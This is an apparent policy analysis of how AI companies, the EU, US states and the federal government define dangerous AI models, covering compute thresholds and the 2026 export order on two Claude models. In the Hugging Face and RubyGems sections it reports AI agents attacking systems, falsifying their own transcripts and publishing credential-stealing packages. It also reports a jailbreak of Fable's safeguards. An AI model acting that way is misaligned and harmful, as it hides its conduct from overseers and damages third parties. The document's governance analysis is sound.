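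In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the research threshold again. AI must double the pace of progress compared with what it would have been without AI, and progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. If progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI tools, and the tools only bring it back to normal, the threshold is not met. Anthropic argues that a steady overall pace gives no strong reason to expect runaway acceleration. This makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway acceleration, but it makes the threshold a poor warning of how much a company already depends on AI to build AI.

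Other changes are harder to call looser or stricter. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for advanced weapons concerned help to "moderately resourced state programs". Since a revision in May 2026, the test has been whether a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use a model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. In May 2025 Anthropic also stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against all sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees could steal a model.

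Google DeepMind mostly made its framework stricter. In September 2025 it "sharpened" its critical levels to focus on the worst threats (Google DeepMind, 2025). This risked leaving lesser but still serious dangers without a threshold, and in April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels for some of them. One covers attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that could do significant but not severe harm. There is still no lower level for cyberattack. The same update raised the recommended security against misuse, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's review of the changes.

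### Who controls the line

Only Congress can change the American definition of explosives, although the Attorney General revises the list based on it. HHS and USDA can change the pathogen list, but must first publish a proposal and consider comments. An AI company can change its thresholds without asking anyone outside the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The public might not see the new text until the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* page lists four versions in just under two years.

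AI companies are mostly responsible for enforcing their own safety frameworks, whereas dealing in explosives without a licence is a federal crime, and a laboratory that breaks the pathogen rules can face large fines or criminal charges. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to investigate reports from employees and take "appropriate and proportional" corrective action. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It judged the risk minimal and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. A pathogen laboratory that missed a deadline could not extend it on its own authority, though Anthropic's disclosure was commendable.

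California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The answer may also depend on which document a court looks at. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate "Frontier Governance Framework" to explain how it meets such laws (OpenAI, 2026). It still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices beyond what the law requires.

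Outsiders can challenge a legal classification, but under the frameworks nobody outside the company can force it to reconsider one. Rocket hobbyists went to court and got their fuel removed from the explosives list, and anyone could comment on the proposal to remove *Brucella* from the pathogen list. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed its research threshold and the public version omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot block a release. OpenAI promises outside testing if it decides that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

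The frameworks also change who has reason to dispute a label. The hobbyists wanted to remove one that a public agency had imposed on them. A developer that considers its model safe has no need to go to court, because it can decline to apply the label. The people with a reason to object are those who might be harmed if the developer is wrong, and they usually cannot see the full test results. A right of appeal copied from explosives law would help them little, because it belongs to the person who was refused a permit.

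### Reasons for flexibility

The companies' best argument for flexible rules is that nobody knows enough to write rigid ones. Anthropic's first policy required a fixed safety margin between a model and its thresholds, but the company later found it could not predict capabilities well enough to calculate one. It also argues that tests chosen in advance can miss new dangers or raise false alarms. Independent researchers largely share this view of the science. Jackson and colleagues write that no consensus exists on how best to model AI risks, and that methods from nuclear power and aerospace depend on engineers being able to specify most failures beforehand.

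Competition is the other main reason. Anthropic fears that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Google DeepMind writes that some safeguards have much less value unless the whole industry adopts them, and it may accept weaker safeguards if equally capable models with few protections are already available. OpenAI also allows itself to weaken safeguards in response to another developer, but only if it publicly acknowledges the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than that developer.

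Critics reply that this freedom leaves little for anyone to rely on. The newsletter article *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor, but says that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure themselves against one another could lower their standards together. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival reduces this danger but does not remove it, because OpenAI could lower its standards as the rival's fall and still remain slightly more protective.

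A framework also depends on the people who carry it out. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI says that the team remains. The public learned of the possible change from a newspaper, whereas moving responsibility for the pathogen list to another department would require a change in the law.

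The argument from uncertainty is a convincing reason to let developers replace tests as soon as they find better ones, but it is much less convincing for consequences, because not knowing exactly how to measure a capability is no reason to leave open what happens once a model has it. The argument from competition applies to consequences too, but it supports common rules for all developers at least as well as it supports discretion. Anthropic accepts this, and writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether it is good enough. Until such an arrangement exists, a company could at least promise that if it loosens a threshold, the old one will still apply to any model already in training.

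## EU and US state laws: classification by training compute and by scale of harm

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that bind every leading AI developer, whatever its own framework promises. Legislators had the same problem as the companies, because nobody can measure a dangerous capability very precisely. They mostly used training compute instead, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and the American states' threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test.

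### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a category for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model also qualifies if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

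The basic test is therefore about ability, but in practice classification depends mostly on the compute threshold. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can also argue that the model is an exception. For example, if a company used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that performed like a much smaller one, it could show the Commission the poor test results, and the Commission could accept or reject the argument.

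The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters (the model's weights);
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its test results, including how autonomously it works and which tools it can use;
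- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered businesses there can use it;
- the number of registered end users.

The criteria are not weighted, much like those for listing a pathogen. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

High-impact capabilities are defined by comparison with the most advanced models, so an older model may stop meeting the definition as the best models improve, even though it can help an attacker as much as before. The compute presumption partly corrects this, because a model's training compute never falls.

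Developers of models in this category must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents. They do not need permission to release the models.

### The Code of Practice and enforcement

The Act defines systemic risk very broadly, so a voluntary Code of Practice specifies four kinds for developers to examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber offences; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it must address manipulation in Europe even though it dropped persuasion from its own framework in 2025.

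Only the Commission enforces these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the Commission has indicated that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code. The code and the Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, so a developer could dispute the Commission's reading of the Act.

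The EU AI Act applies to models on the EU market. It is less clear how far it applies to models that a company uses only internally, which may be its most capable ones.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in 2026, covers models based on their training compute and defines the risks their developers must manage by scale of harm. The text reproduced by CounselStack defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.

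The model must also do one of the following in that incident:

- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This list leaves a gap. If a criminal directed a model step by step through an attack on several hospitals and 60 patients died, the death toll would be high enough, but the attack would apparently fall outside the definition because it involved no listed weapon, a human oversaw it, and the model never evaded anyone's control. The words "single incident" exclude other cases. If criminals used a model to steal $2 million from each of 600 companies in unrelated attacks, the total would be $1.2 billion, but no one incident would come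 close to the threshold.

The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot excuse its model's weapons advice by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives it too. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 has a similar effect.

In California, the developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations has to publish a report when it releases the model and notify the state of certain incidents. If the developer's annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million, it also has to publish a safety framework. Exceeding the compute threshold does not mean that California considers the model dangerous. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. A crude test is easier to defend when a developer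 whose harmless model exceeds the threshold only has to do some extra paperwork.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow California's law. All three were in place by October 2026, when the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* compared them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the three laws share the 10²⁶ training-compute threshold and the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. All three also use revenue to identify large developers, which have extra duties.

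The states differ more in enforcement. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York and Illinois generally allow 72 hours. Those two states can fine developers up to $3 million for repeat violations, three times California's maximum. Illinois also requires large developers to hire independent auditors.

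| Question | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| What does the label cover? | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier models and the companies that train them |
| By what test? | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who decides? | The developer notifies; the Commission decides disputed cases and can designate other models | The legislature sets the threshold; the developer counts its operations |
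| What follows? | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Public reports and incident reports; a safety framework for large developers; audits in Illinois |
| How does it come off? | A successful rebuttal or reassessment | Lawmakers or regulators would have to change the threshold |

### Inputs, abilities and outcomes

These laws combine three criteria for defining a dangerous model, which can classify the same model differently. For a model that could help criminals black out a region, the *input* criterion is how much compute was used to train it. The *ability* criterion is whether it can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs the grid. The *outcome* criterion is whether a blackout would kill enough people or destroy enough property.

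The training-compute rule is the easiest to apply but the least connected to the danger. It covers a model trained with a lot of compute even if that model is bad at hacking, and it misses a model trained with less compute that is very good at it. The EU's concentration limits for bomb ingredients work better because a chemical's concentration largely determines how useful it is to a bomb-maker. Compute doesn't determine a model's abilities as closely, since two developers can use the same number of operations and get quite different models.

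A rule based on a model's abilities addresses the danger more directly, but someone must run the tests and decide which score is too high. The US government has taken this approach for its category of "covered frontier models", which depends on a classified test of cyber capabilities, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

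An outcome rule directly targets the harm legislators want to prevent. But applying it before an accident requires forecasting that harm, and SB 53 leaves the forecast largely to the developer. The state can measure the actual harm only after an accident, when it is too late to protect the victims.

### Claude models below the threshold

A disclosure by Anthropic on 4 December 2026 is a good test of the compute threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reports that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. A passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, adds that many of them used "considerably less". IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish,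 another Anthropic co-founder, attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

The largest models may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Mythos and Fable probably exceeded the threshold, and perhaps Opus 5.5 did too. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that training methods developed since are about three times as efficient. If so, a developer using those methods could now train an equally capable model with about 10²⁶ operations. Only months after its release, a model whose hacking skills led Anthropic to restrict access could then be matched by one trained with compute near SB 53's threshold.

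Anthropic would still have to publish a safety framework under SB 53, because one model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations makes a company a frontier developer, and Anthropic's revenue is well over $500 million. But the duty to report incidents covers only frontier models. If a Claude model below the threshold escaped and caused 60 deaths, the law would not require Anthropic to report it. A company efficient enough to keep all its models below the threshold would have no duties under the law.

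Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that lawmakers lower the threshold to 10²⁵. It expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors' because it believes it trains more efficiently. The lower threshold would be an improvement, though probably a temporary one. If training efficiency tripled every year, about two years of gains would offset the tenfold reduction (3 × 3 = 9).

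The EU's approach is better designed for this problem. Its threshold is already at 10²⁵, and the Commission can designate a capable model below it or exempt a weak one above it. Compute is then a first filter that officials can correct. But to designate models below the threshold, officials need reliable information about them, and developers do not have to notify the Commission about those models.

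Replacing compute with another measure of training would not necessarily help. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports figures from Kaplan's post. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

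### How the statutes count compute

SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer therefore cannot stay below the threshold by moving work from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The smaller Claude models still fall outside the law, because Anthropic's figures already include reinforcement learning, as McCandlish confirmed.

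Counting compute across versions could matter when a company builds one model on top of another. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10²⁵ operations on a first version and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, for a total of 9 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold. If the developer later trains the same model with another 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the new version becomes a frontier model, even if it is only slightly better. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably both continue training their models this way. It isn't clear whether Anthropic's figures include compute from earlier versions, so some Claude models could be over the legal threshold even though the company counts them as below it.

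The wording is less helpful with *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. The small model can learn much of what the larger one can do with a fraction of the compute. SB 53 does not mention the compute used to train the larger model or to produce its output. The preamble to the EU's Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but does not mention the compute used to train the model that generated it.

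Compute thresholds can also fail to cover people who modify somebody else's model. Under SB 53, whether someone is a frontier developer depends on how much compute they used, or intend to use, to train the model. A small company that trained an open-weight frontier model to stop refusing requests and published the result would use a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations, so it would not be a frontier developer, even though it had removed the model's safeguards. The Commission's guidelines have a similar gap, because they generally treat a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model, and removing a model's refusals takes far less.

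### The Hugging Face break-in

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to California, the attack on Hugging Face during OpenAI's test in July 2026 did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish blamed the law's reliance on a cutoff of 10²⁶ training operations. However, the Institute for Law & AI notes that public information does not show whether the internal model mainly responsible was below that cutoff.

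The definition of a "critical safety incident" is a more convincing explanation of why the Hugging Face attack was not reportable. Loss of control of a frontier model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. The attack caused none of these harms, so a lower compute threshold would not have made it reportable on these grounds.

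A fourth category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. It might have applied, because some of the roughly 1,200 agents involved falsified their own transcripts. But the deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a developer reluctant to report can easily doubt that it does.

OpenAI did report the attack to the Commission, although the EU's rules are not much clearer. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which lawyers seem to understand as physical property. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, and the institute argues that these include attacks by a model as well as on one. Because the rules are unclear, reporting depends a good deal on the developer's goodwill. OpenAI did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems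 with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

The institute recommends that California require reports of observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not anyone is hurt. It also recommends that the duty cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This is a better fix than lowering the threshold, because a company would not have to work out a model's compute before reporting that the model had escaped. The duty would still not cover a developer that had never trained a model above the threshold.

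*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review the next month in *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). The resulting recommendations include state safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These measures would be much more demanding than a duty to publish reports, so a mistaken classification would also have more serious effects.

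### The proposed FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would write much of SB 53 into federal law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated 22 July and sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the figures of 50 victims and $1 billion. It changes several other definitions:

| Point | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Help that is not publicly available with the same weapons or a cyber weapon |
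| Theft of weights or loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable without any injury |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Largest developers | No separate category | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |

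Adding cyber weapons would probably close the gap in the hospital example, because it would no longer matter that a human had directed the attack. The new definition of an incident would also cover break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, if the model was above the compute threshold. The spending requirement is less sensible because spending, like compute, is an input. A company that trained dangerous models cheaply could avoid a large developer's duties just as it could avoid the compute threshold.

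The bill also sets a safety standard, under which precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Licensed private organisations would assess whether the largest developers meet this standard. American judges weigh similar factors when they decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, but usually after an accident has caused a particular loss. The assessors would have to compare benefits and disasters that have not happened yet.

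The bill's most serious flaw is that it would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The Under Secretary would review the threshold at least every two years, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models need less compute, so the threshold would have to fall to keep covering them. Congress would have to pass another law to lower it. Anthropic's figures make this restriction hard to justify, though Obernolte introduced the bill more than four months before Kaplan published them.

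An earlier draft, which Obernolte released in June with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have stopped states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expected this to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 most. The draft also omitted the "single incident" requirement, which the July bill restored.

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. In November, Newsom was still urging Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom as governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on the state's recommendations. California may therefore rewrite its definitions before Congress votes on the FRONTIER Act, which copies the current ones.

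## US federal action in 2026: a secret cyber threshold and an export order on two models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a category for AI models with strong hacking skills. The threshold for the category is secret, and testing is voluntary. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide.

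### The NSA's threshold

Executive Order 14409 followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its first Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decide which models are "covered frontier models". The director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director. The decision depends on a benchmark, or standard set of tests, of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities".

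According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the benchmark and the threshold are both classified, and officials share them with developers only "as appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order contains no other definition of a covered frontier model. The order does not mention training compute, so a model that took little compute to train could be covered if it did well enough on the benchmark.

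Some secrecy is reasonable, because published test tasks could show criminals which attacks worry the NSA most, and a developer might train a model to score just below a known threshold. But outsiders cannot check whether the NSA treats similar models alike. Unlike ATF in the rocket-fuel case, the NSA may well have a number, but only a small group can argue about whether it is the right one. The order also expressly gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

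The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model still in development was covered. If so, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The public might have to wait longer than these partners. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Trump had dropped an earlier plan for a 90-day review after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones.

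The order also treats covered models as useful for defence, and the label is partly a way of deciding who gets a powerful model first. The order directs officials to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a requirement for government permission to develop or release a model. Officials therefore cannot use this section as their authority for a licensing scheme. Commentators often describe it as a ban on mandatory licensing, but it is narrower than that because officials can still use other laws, as the Commerce Department soon did.

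### The export order from launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI chief, wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) gives this account in detail. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic said that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable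 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Its main demand was that Anthropic apply for a licence before providing either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was (quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

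The restriction applied to foreigners living in the US and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. American customers therefore lost access too, although the letter did not prohibit them from using the models. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

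Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on 15 June. Three days later, a bipartisan group of four House members sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models could do the same things, and what criteria it would use to lift the restriction (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). One of the four members, Jay Obernolte, later sponsored the FRONTIER Act.

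Lutnick partly eased the order on 26 June. Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff could use the model again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Fable stayed blocked, although it was the version with stronger safeguards. This difference would make sense if officials cared mostly about who was using the models, because they had approved every organisation on the Mythos list, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable.

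On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. According to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), 18 days passed between the first letter and the last. Fable returned on 1 July with a new filter. Anthropic reports that the filter blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon found, but that it also stops harmless programming requests more often.

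The withdrawal had conditions. Reuters reported that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to tell it about any malicious activity. The German broadcaster DW also listed a promise to look actively for security problems and deal with them. Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

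### How a letter can create a licence requirement

Lutnick used the Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use goods, software and technical information. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS would normally publish a proposal and consider comments before making a new general rule. It can avoid this delay by telling a single company in writing that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, because the duty begins when BIS informs the company.

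BIS has often sent such letters to chip companies. For example, if it suspects that a Chinese customer is involved in a weapons programme, it can require a licence for sales to that customer only. The letters are usually private, and broader public rules sometimes follow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner instead of a few suspect buyers.

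Lutnick cited two main legal bases, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds problems with how he used them. One was 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which regulates military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It would be a natural basis for keeping Mythos from a Chinese military agency, but it is a strange reason to stop a Canadian programmer from using Fable. Lutnick also did not say which military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

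The other basis, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), fits the subject better. It allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. But the House members read a later part of the same section as requiring consultation between agencies and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology, and they asked Lutnick whether he had skipped these steps. An interim control that had to wait for public comments would be of little use in an emergency. But if the department can keep such a control in place "until further notice", as the letter put it, calling it "interim" does little to limit how long it lasts.

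### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Export law can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the US, the release counts as a *deemed export* to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If Fable's weights were controlled and Anthropic gave a copy to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, that would probably count as exporting them to Canada. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under this rule.

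Ordinary Fable users receive answers from a model running on Anthropic's machines, but never its weights. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a "release", and that potential access to technology alone is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Harvard Law Review therefore considers it "a considerable stretch" to call a model's answer a release of the model. If an answer is not a release, Lutnick had no authority to restrict foreign users inside the US.

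It is unclear whether anything controlled crosses a border when someone abroad uses a model. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that "access to capability rather than possession of technology" crosses it. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise describes the order as extending technology-transfer laws to the mere use of a model.

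The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could use distillation, training its own model on Fable's answers without seeing the weights. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing distillation to recovering source code from object code, the form of a program that computers run. A skilled programmer can sometimes do this, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports.

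The comparison is helpful but not decisive, because regulators chose to write that exclusion and have written nothing about distillation. A better reply is that distillation takes a very large number of questions, so the danger might justify limiting bulk use or banning particular laboratories, but it hardly justifies cutting off someone who asks Fable to check a contract.

A different theory is that some of Fable's answers could themselves be controlled. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. Instructions that helped someone build such a tool could therefore be controlled technology, even if they came from a chatbot. But most of what people ask Fable for has nothing to do with controlled items. On this theory,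 the government could justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed. The letter did not mention particular answers or controlled items either.

Two further points count against the order. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover remote use, though they sometimes pass a bill just to settle a doubt. The regulations also exempt widely disseminated software. If letting people use a model counts as releasing it, Anthropic could argue that it had already released Fable to the general public. That argument would not help with Mythos, which only a few organisations had.

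Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face. That seems right for the weights and for Anthropic employees who work with them directly, but the Harvard Law Review's argument is stronger for ordinary users, whom the order affected most.

### Model weights as a controlled item

A year earlier, the government had given up a more suitable tool, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have put model weights on the export control list, under category 4E091. The list is public and describes items by type, so developers could have checked it before releasing a model. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule because it would have "stifled American innovation".

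The category would have required a licence to send weights abroad, much as the government once did for encryption software. It would not have settled the dispute over Fable, because a rule about copies of the weights does not cover people who only send prompts. It also excluded open-weight models, since, as Reddie notes, nobody can contain them after publication.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, sued the government in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion had a contract to use Fable and was building it into its products, but some of its developers worked from Canada.

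Legion argued that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion also accused the government of exceeding its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The emergency powers act bars controls on "informational materials" to protect the free flow of information, and Legion claimed that Fable and its answers were such materials. This argument was secondary because Lutnick had relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such limit.

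The court never ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the law firm that represented Legion. No judgment therefore prevents the government from sending a similar letter to another developer. Other short-lived orders may also escape review, because they can do most of their damage before a judge can consider them.

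### Speed, trust and other models

The government's case begins with the need to act quickly. Fable was already in public use when officials heard about the weakness, and a new regulation would have taken months. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. This urgency is a good reason to allow some kind of emergency power over AI models, but it doesn't explain why the letter gave no reasons. Officials described the problem to journalists the same day, so they could presumably have described it to Anthropic in writing.

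Officials also thought the danger was serious. Sacks said the weakness made a cyberweapon usable, and Fox Business reported that it gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said nobody had raised this in the conversations about Fable. Another official gave a different reason in Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which could happen within weeks.

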